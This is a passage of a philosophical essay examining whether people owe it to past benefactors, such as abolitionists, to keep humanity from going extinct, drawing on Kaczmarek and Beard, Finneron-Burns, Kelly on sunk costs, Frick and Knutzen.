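Someone could object that the dead have no right to impose duties on people who asked them for nothing. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that one may not give people benefits and then demand payment, for example by throwing books into their houses and sending them a bill. That would be a kind of extortion. If benefactors could create duties by making a sacrifice, anyone willing to suffer enough could impose obligations on strangers at will.

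The British philosopher Brian Barry gave a gentler example. If a stranger offers you a toffee apple, and you accept and enjoy it, are you obliged to hand out toffee apples to other people? Barry thought not. His example is a problem for the view that each generation must pass on benefits because it has received them. In *Three models of intergenerational reciprocity* (2009), Gosseries tests reciprocity views against this kind of objection. He then asks why, even if receiving something does create a debt, it should be owed to later generations rather than earlier ones, or the reverse.

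Karnein raises a different difficulty for such views. Suppose one generation destroys a fifth of the world. If the next generation owes its successors only what it received, it may apparently destroy another fifth. If it must instead hand on the damaged world intact, or leave what its successors could reasonably want, then its duty rests on some other standard, and it is unclear why duties to the future should depend on gifts from the past at all.

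The Unfinished Business Account avoids some of this. On this account, people should promote the good that a sacrifice made possible, which may be much greater than what the benefactor gave up, not just match what they received. It also answers the question about direction, since people make a benefactor's sacrifice worthwhile by helping those she meant to help. Karnein's suspicion that the past is superfluous makes sense when there will be future people with rights of their own. But a defender of the No Complainants Claim thinks that nobody can complain of never having existed, and if that is right, a complaint from the past would not be superfluous.

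Barry's example also changes when the gift is costly. If the stranger spent his last coins on the toffee apple and went hungry so that you could have it, you do seem to wrong him by dropping it in the gutter. But you still don't seem to owe toffee apples to anybody else. A duty not to waste a gift is easier to accept than a duty to extend its benefits to new people, and it is not obvious which of these the thousand-year people violate. They have enjoyed their inheritance and thrown none of it away, but they decline to produce more people to enjoy it. Kaczmarek and Beard would say that the gift was for those people too, which is true of only some sacrifices.

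One natural defense of such duties compares them with wills and trust funds. A grandmother leaves money to educate her descendants, some of whom are not yet born. Her grandson, who administers the fund, never asked for it, but he may not spend it on a yacht. Nobody would accuse her of extortion for imposing this duty on him. People regularly acquire duties through other people's generosity, and the law enforces many of them.

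But the grandson could usually have said no, since an heir can normally refuse a bequest and a person named as trustee in a will can normally decline to serve. If he accepts, he takes on the duties along with the property. Nobody had that choice about living in a world without slavery. People grow up with languages, medicines and liberties that others worked and sacrificed for, and by the time they are old enough to refuse, they have already had most of the benefit. The trustee's duties are fair largely because he could have avoided them, so on this crucial point the comparison supports the opposite conclusion.

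Jeff could presumably have refused the liver as well. But suppose he was unconscious throughout, and woke to learn that a stranger had given up ten years of life to save him. He might reasonably resent having had no say, but it would be odd for him to conclude that he may now drink as if nothing had happened. He still seems to have some reason to take care of the liver Michael gave him, though perhaps a weaker one than if he had agreed to the operation. If that is right, someone can have a duty not to waste a gift they never accepted, although accepting it would make the duty stronger.

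Michael also differs from an extortionist, who threatens people to get something for himself. Michael wants Jeff to live, and Jeff discharges the duty this creates mainly by living well. Kaczmarek and Beard limit such duties further. They hold that nobody can oblige another person to accept a greater sacrifice than they accepted themselves, and that obligations to the past should broadly fit people's long-term interests and their idea of a good life. These limits make it hard to exploit strangers by giving things up on their behalf, but they don't remove all the unfairness. A man who sacrifices a great deal for people who would rather he hadn't can still leave them with a reason to do what they don't want to do.

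### Throwing good money after bad

Even if the dead can create duties in this way, an economist might say that it is a mistake to consider past sacrifices. Suppose a town has spent £8 million on a bridge that will be worth £10 million when finished, and then learns that finishing it will cost another £12 million. The town should stop, because it would be paying £12 million for something worth £10 million. A councillor who argues that the town must go on because stopping would waste the first £8 million commits the sunk cost fallacy. That money is gone whatever the town does, so it should not affect the decision. If finishing would cost only £6 million, the town should go on, even though the bridge would then have cost £14 million in all.

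Someone who says that humanity must continue because abolitionists gave up so much sounds rather like the councillor. Their lives are gone too.

The American philosopher Thomas Kelly argued in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004) that reasoning of this sort isn't always a mistake. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), he pointed out that a person might prefer that other people's sacrifices not be in vain, and that sometimes she can ensure this. For example, if others have worked on a valuable project and can no longer complete it, she can *redeem* their efforts by finishing it.

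Suppose three people died building the bridge, and the town would gladly spend £2 million so that their work isn't wasted. It might spend the same amount on a memorial, and nobody would call that irrational. This raises the value of finishing the bridge to £12 million, so paying that much is no longer a mistake. The deaths are still in the past, but what they were for depends partly on what the town does next. If finishing the bridge would cost £100 million, the town should leave it unfinished and build the memorial.

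Kelly's defence therefore differs from the usual excuses for honouring sunk costs. Marginal Revolution mentions two of them. A person may want to show others that she is reliable, and, as Nozick suggested, someone who always finishes what he starts may choose his projects more carefully. Neither reason helps a last generation, because it has no successors to impress and few projects left to start.

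Brian Weatherson (2004), in *Sunk Costs*, found Kelly's idea interesting but wanted a fuller theory of which past actions are worth redeeming. His example was the Boston Red Sox, who kept playing Tony Clark long after it was clear that he would never justify his $5 million salary. A team shouldn't lose games to redeem a bad contract. The Unfinished Business Account supplies part of that theory. The Red Sox had nothing to redeem because they had made no supererogatory sacrifice for anyone's good.

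However, some cases that do meet its conditions are worrying. *Sacrificed for what?* (The Christian Century, 2014) reports that as Iraq's government was losing ground to insurgents in 2014, the Chicago Tribune urged the Obama administration to "do everything possible to defend the sacrifice" of nearly 4,500 dead American service members. Many of them had volunteered, and at least some must have hoped to do Iraqis some good. But if 4,500 deaths are a reason to fight on, and another 4,500 die as a result, there will then be twice as much reason to continue.

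Seth Lazar examines a similar problem in *Moral Sunk Costs*. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless you stop it. Pulling a lever may stop it, but may instead send it round a loop, where it kills one person and comes back towards the five. Somebody else is then put on the loop and you have to choose again. Suppose one expected death is the most that saving the five could justify, and you have already killed one person. Some philosophers say you should consider only what lies ahead, so if pulling the lever was right the first time, it is right every time, however many people have died. Others say you have reached the limit and must stop, even if the next pull would risk only somebody's finger. Lazar defends a view in between, on which each failure weakens the reason to go on but never eliminates it.

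The deaths don't make it more important to save the five on any of these views. Lazar notes that some people think they do, and that this fits common intuitions, but sets the idea aside to ask whether past costs can count against going on. Kaczmarek and Beard need something like that idea to be true. They can fairly point out that the people on the loop didn't volunteer, and that their own principle gives nobody a reason to fight on where no good can come of it. Their limit on what one person can demand of another also helps, but it applies to each benefactor separately, and there are always new benefactors in a long war.

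Kelly's defence gives some support to the argument against human extinction, because it shows that caring about past sacrifices need not be a fallacy. But even if a person might reasonably prefer that others not have died in vain, it does not follow that she owes this to them. The town may finish the bridge for the sake of the three dead workers, but it would hardly wrong them if it built the memorial and spent the rest of the money on a hospital.

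Kelly was also concerned with efforts that would otherwise come to nothing, but the abolitionists helped to free people who would have lived and died as slaves, and no later extinction can undo that. Anyone who says the living must still redeem the abolitionists' efforts by keeping humanity going has to hold that a sacrifice can be incomplete even after it has succeeded. This view may be wishful thinking. The philosopher Gilbert Harman, whom Marginal Revolution also quotes on this subject, observed that people so want their past efforts to have led to something valuable that they often adopt new ends to make those efforts look like means. People who want humanity to survive may do the same with the efforts of the dead.

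## Is humanity's survival what the sacrifices call for, and at what cost?

Even if the living can wrong an abolitionist by wasting what he gave them, it isn't obvious that letting humanity end would waste it, or that he could fairly ask them to give up much to keep humanity going.

### How much good is enough?

Finneron-Burns objects in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* that "realising the benefits" of a sacrifice could mean several things. If it means doing at least as much good as the abolitionist lost, a single freed family may have done so within a few decades. If it means achieving what he was fighting for, the benefits came with emancipation, or will come when there are no slaves anywhere. Neither meaning has much to do with humanity's survival. Extinction clearly prevents people from realising the benefits only if they must realise *all* the good that his death made possible.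 But by that standard nobody has ever realised the benefits of anything, since a little more good could always have come of it.

Kaczmarek and Beard describe her as testing several cut-offs of this kind. They reply that worthwhileness comes in degrees, which answers the charge of ambiguity but makes it very easy to wrong the dead. If any shortfall counts, people wrong the abolitionist a little every time they waste an afternoon. Kaczmarek and Beard can accept this, because they think an act can be wrong in one respect and still be permissible overall. Extinction would differ from these small wrongs because it prevents an enormous amount of good.

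But if the amount of good is what matters, the abolitionist's sacrifice may not call for humanity's *survival*. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’* (2024), discusses what Johann Frick calls the Argument from Additional Lives. If the reason to avoid extinction is that more happy people should exist, it is no worse for trillions of them to live at the same time before humanity dies out than for the same number to live over a much longer period. Similarly, a short, crowded future might do as much to make the abolitionist's sacrifice worthwhile as a long, sparsely populated one.

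Humanity will end some day whatever anyone does. If sacrifices can be more or less worthwhile, its eventual end doesn't mean they were all in vain, because a later end can be better than an earlier one.

Later extinction isn't necessarily better. Toby Handfield writes in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* that the most important reasons to delay it will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations, while impartial reasons will probably favour a quicker end. Those generations may therefore face a tragic conflict. On Kaczmarek and Beard's account, a duty to the dead depends on the good still to come, so it isn't always a reason to live on, even if it resembles one of these attachments. If the last few centuries would bring only misery, prolonging them would not make anyone's sacrifice more worthwhile, and the abolitionist would have no complaint if people chose not to continue.

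### Does the argument assume what it has to prove?

When Michael gives up part of his liver, Jeff benefits. Finneron-Burns observes that if human survival is supposed to be like this, someone or something must benefit from it too. This could be humanity itself or the people who would come to exist. Kaczmarek and Beard prefer the second answer, which requires that people can benefit from being brought into existence ("existential benefits"). Finneron-Burns objects that this begs the question, because they were trying to persuade people who see nothing wrong with never creating anyone.

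Defenders of the No Complainants Claim, which says that failing to create a happy child wrongs nobody, can still agree that a happy life is good for the child who lives it. Even contractualists can agree, as Beard and Kaczmarek had argued in their companion paper. Defenders of the claim deny that this good gives anyone a moral reason to have the child, but the argument from the past doesn't depend on there being such a reason. The good in future lives matters to the argument only as a measure of how worthwhile past sacrifices turn out to be.

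For example, suppose a man ruins his health digging a well in an empty valley, hoping that families will settle there. If the families never had children, they wouldn't wrong the children they could have had. But if they do have children who grow up drinking from the well, it would be absurd to leave those children out when judging what good it did. So the good of a life can count towards the worth of a sacrifice even if nobody had to create that life for its own sake. It is harder to say whether families who could easily have moved to the valley wrong the man by staying where they are, and many people will say that they don't.

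Kaczmarek and Beard admit that they beg the question against anyone who denies existential benefits altogether, but they offer two reasons to think that few people will hold that view.

One argument resembles Parfit's about Sam. Most people think that creating a miserable life is wrong because it is bad for the person who has to live it, so it seems arbitrary to deny that a happy life can be good for someone. Jonathan Bennett, in *On maximizing happiness* (1978), explained why creating miserable people is wrong without comparing their lives with anything. In his view, it is wrong because there will be real misery for an actual person, not because a merely possible person is threatened. By the same reasoning, creating a happy person means real happiness for an actual person. The two cases still differ in who can complain, since Sam will exist and the happy child who is never conceived will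 not, and the No Complainants Claim rests only on that difference.

Their other reason is gratitude. If a nuclear war had broken out during the Cold War, many people now alive would never have been born. Preventing the war didn't make these people better off than they would otherwise have been, because they wouldn't have existed. Yet they are grateful to those who worked to prevent it, as they are to the people who ended slavery and eradicated smallpox. This gratitude seems appropriate. Kaczmarek and Beard ask what could explain it if these achievements weren't good for the people who feel it.

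One answer is that preventing the war was simply good, without being good *for* anybody in particular. They don't find this appealing, though they allow that others might. A more ordinary explanation is that a woman born in 1990 may be grateful to Petrov because he helped save her parents. Still, it would be strange for her to add that he had done nothing for her. The argument from misery seems stronger, however, because people feel grateful for many reasons and can't always tell those reasons apart.

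### Could humanity itself be the beneficiary?

If humanity were the beneficiary, the argument would not need existential benefits. Finneron-Burns interprets benefiting humanity as making it last longer, and rejects the idea because length seems to be the wrong measure. A single human being who lived for two billion years might do less for humanity than six billion people living together over the next five thousand years.

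Kaczmarek and Beard agree about the two billion years but think humanity's good could involve more than how long it lasts. They cite Frick, who holds that humanity has *final value*, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. He imagines a world in which each generation dies and vanishes without a trace before the next is born. The species survives, but it has no history or traditions, and parents never know their children, so most of what seems uniquely valuable about humanity is gone.

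Frick's account explains well why survival might matter more than the number of happy lives. But something can be valuable for its own sake without being a beneficiary. A cathedral may be worth preserving for itself, but mending its roof isn't good for the cathedral the way a liver is good for Jeff. The Unfinished Business Account requires the giver to have made a greater good possible for a beneficiary, so it would need some rewording for humanity's final value to meet that requirement.

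In her 2024 article, Finneron-Burns raises a different problem with Frick's claim that people can cherish or protect something of final value without wanting more instances of it. The claim is true of the Great Sphinx of Giza, which nobody needs to duplicate. But she argues that humanity is more like a forest, which survives only if new trees replace those that die. If respecting the value of humans never requires creating more of them, people can respect it fully while humanity dies out. Frick has told her that he does not intend this implication.

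She also describes cases in which the species survives but humanity, in the sense people care about, arguably does not. A virus might destroy everyone's ability to reason, or a totalitarian world government might make every life wretched. An abolitionist would hardly think that people had made good use of his sacrifice if the species lasted another million years in slavery. So survival is not enough, and it may not be necessary either. Finneron-Burns considers a future in which human minds have moved into machines that make discoveries and enjoy their lives. She would say that humanity had gone extinct, whereas Ord would count new kinds of moral agents as part of humanity. If we owe it to the dead to bring about the good their sacrifices made possible, it is hard to see why it should matter to them whether the people enjoying it have human bodies.

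*Why Prevent Human Extinction?* argues that views which value humanity itself, as well as the welfare of future people, will inevitably run into conflicts. Finneron-Burns gives an example in which the good of humanity conflicts with the good of individual people. If climate change really could wipe out humanity, avoiding extinction might require the living to give up so much that they suffer for the sake of the species. She is unsure whether humanity's value could outweigh their suffering.

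According to Western University's page *Elizabeth Finneron-Burns*, her current project on the ethics of human extinction still includes the question of whether people have an obligation to their ancestors to preserve the species. Few others have taken up that question. Cambridge University Press' *Crossref Citations*, which runs to 2024, lists eight works that cite Kaczmarek and Beard's original article, six of them by Finneron-Burns, Knutzen, or Kaczmarek and Beard themselves.

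### What may the heirs refuse?

Even if past sacrifices call for humanity's survival, the dead may be entitled to it only if it doesn't demand too much of the living. Kaczmarek and Beard's limits on the size of the heirs' sacrifice, and on its fit with the heirs' own interests and ideals, apply here too. In their reply to Finneron-Burns, they add that whether a reason from the past amounts to an obligation depends on at least three things: how worthwhile the past sacrifice would be with and without the beneficiary's help, how much the beneficiary would have to give up to help, and how well the obligation fits people's disposition to bear such burdens even when they don't have to.

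This last condition presumably keeps morality from requiring people to live in ways that are alien to them. But it also makes the duty to continue humanity strongest for people who would have continued it anyway. The duty would be weakest for a generation that had lost all interest in having successors, even though that generation would most need a reason to have them.

Kaczmarek and Beard connect their limits with the American philosopher Frances Kamm's distinction between two ways in which a duty can be strong. One is how much a person must be prepared to give up to fulfil it, and the other is how it ranks when it conflicts with other duties. A duty can be strong in one way and weak in the other. For example, a promise to meet for lunch may oblige someone to cross the city in heavy rain, but still give way at once to a stranger's emergency. The limits mostly concern how much a person must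 give up, so they offer little guidance on whether a government should, for the sake of the dead, spend money on preventing extinction that it could have spent on people who are hungry now.

The effort to keep humanity going could be very intimate, because some people must bear children. Suppose Anna promised her grandmother that she would have a child, but now doesn't want one. Perhaps she should feel bad about the promise, but hardly anyone would say that she must go through a pregnancy to keep it. If she never promised anything and a child was merely her grandmother's dying wish, she has even less reason to have one.

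Now suppose that secret police once tortured Anna's grandmother to find out where the family's children were hiding. She told them nothing because she wanted the family to live on, and Anna exists as a result. Her sacrifice seems different from a wish. Anna might well consider it when deciding whether to become pregnant, and she wouldn't be confused to do so. This gives some support to the idea that great sacrifices create reasons. But Anna still doesn't seem to have a duty to become pregnant.

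The rule against demanding a greater sacrifice than one made can't explain why Anna may refuse to have a child, since for most women pregnancy is much less of an ordeal than torture. Anna could say that motherhood doesn't fit her conception of a good life. But even if it did fit and she were simply reluctant, most people would think the decision was hers. A better explanation seems to be that people have a right over their own bodies that no benefactor can override, however much that benefactor suffered. If so, the *kind* of cost matters as well as its size. Kaczmarek and Beard's description of their limits allows for this.

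In practice this conflict may rarely arise. Humanity doesn't need Anna's child as long as enough other people want children, and most of what the living could do to prevent extinction doesn't involve pregnancy. For example, they could pay for asteroid monitoring and pandemic preparation. A duty to the dead could easily require them to do this, although they already have excellent reasons to do it for their own sake.

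Parfit's thousand-year people are in a much harder position, because anyone who gave up the long life to have children would lose more than nine hundred years. An abolitionist who died at twenty-five lost perhaps fifty, and if nobody can demand a greater sacrifice than they made, measured in years of life, no one who ever lived gave up enough to demand this one. An early death is also unlikely to serve the long-term interests of someone who could live another nine centuries.

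Given these limits, in the case that prompted this discussion, Kaczmarek and Beard can say that the long-lived wrong the dead, but they must allow that the long-lived may be justified, like the neighbours with the new kitchen. That falls well short of Parfit's view that the choice is *very* wrong.

Much depends on how much people would have to give up, though. If they could have children at thirty and take the treatment at forty, they could keep both humanity and nearly all of their nine hundred years. The dead would then have a far stronger complaint against those who chose not to have children. Perhaps many benefactors together could also demand more than any one of them could alone. If a million people each gave up fifty years, it isn't obvious that the heirs may compare their own loss with only one of those sacrifices. But if claims add up, the limit would give the heirs hardly any protection,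 because the number of past benefactors is enormous and keeps growing.

### Work that nobody is owed

Bennett thought there was something to regret about an early extinction even if nobody has any claim on the living. He denied that the happiness of possible people is a reason to create them, but he still wanted humanity to continue. As Knutzen quotes him, he felt that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", because it had been exciting and some long undertakings were still incomplete. He hinted at a duty to finish important business, but in the end he treated his attitude as a personal preference that others need not share.

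Knutzen tries to turn this preference into a reason. Some things have *perpetuation-value*, meaning it is good for them to continue. Others have *progress-value*, meaning they have a goal and it is good to reach it or at least get nearer. Art seems to have perpetuation-value. Picasso is supposed to have said after seeing the cave paintings at Lascaux, "We have learned nothing in twelve thousand years," and it would make little sense to ask when humanity will finish painting. Science, by contrast, aims at a systematic understanding of nature, and people can tell that they have come closer to it.

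Having started something is no reason to finish it. A climber halfway up a mountain has a reason to go on only if reaching the top would be worth something, and Knutzen says the same of humanity's projects. The view therefore avoids the sunk cost fallacy.

Knutzen thinks the value of science goes beyond making people better off. It would be meaningful for human beings to find a unified theory of physics, in Knutzen's view, even if it left everyone exactly as happy as before. One might object that a completed physics that did nobody any good might be as pointless as people forming a vast chain of lights that would look beautiful from space, where no one will ever see it. Knutzen has some sympathy with this worry, but replies that the people who take part in science care about understanding nature, and are right to, whereas the chain of lights is meant for a spectator who isn't there.

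Knutzen compares science to a relay race lasting several lifetimes, in which the early runners share in the victory although they don't live to see it. But people need not finish the race for the early runners' sake. Knutzen is "quite skeptical" that gratitude for past sacrifices, or a duty to make them worthwhile, explains why extinction would be bad, and sets such reasons aside without arguing against them at length. Readers who find them convincing can add the value of unfinished work as a further reason.

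This view is in one way easier to believe than Kaczmarek and Beard's, because it doesn't have to explain how anyone can wrong the dead, and it applies even if no scientist ever sacrificed anything. But since it doesn't claim that extinction wrongs the dead, it doesn't identify anyone whom extinction wrongs. A defender of the No Complainants Claim can agree that it would be a great pity to stop before physics was finished, and still think that people are free to stop.

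Knutzen accepts that if humanity completed its worthwhile collective tasks and no new ones remained, extinction would no longer be bad in this way, though it might still be bad in others. The thousand-year people could perhaps complete those tasks themselves, since a physicist among them would have centuries to work. Kaczmarek and Beard's reason would still apply after the last discovery, because more good lives could come from earlier people's sacrifices.
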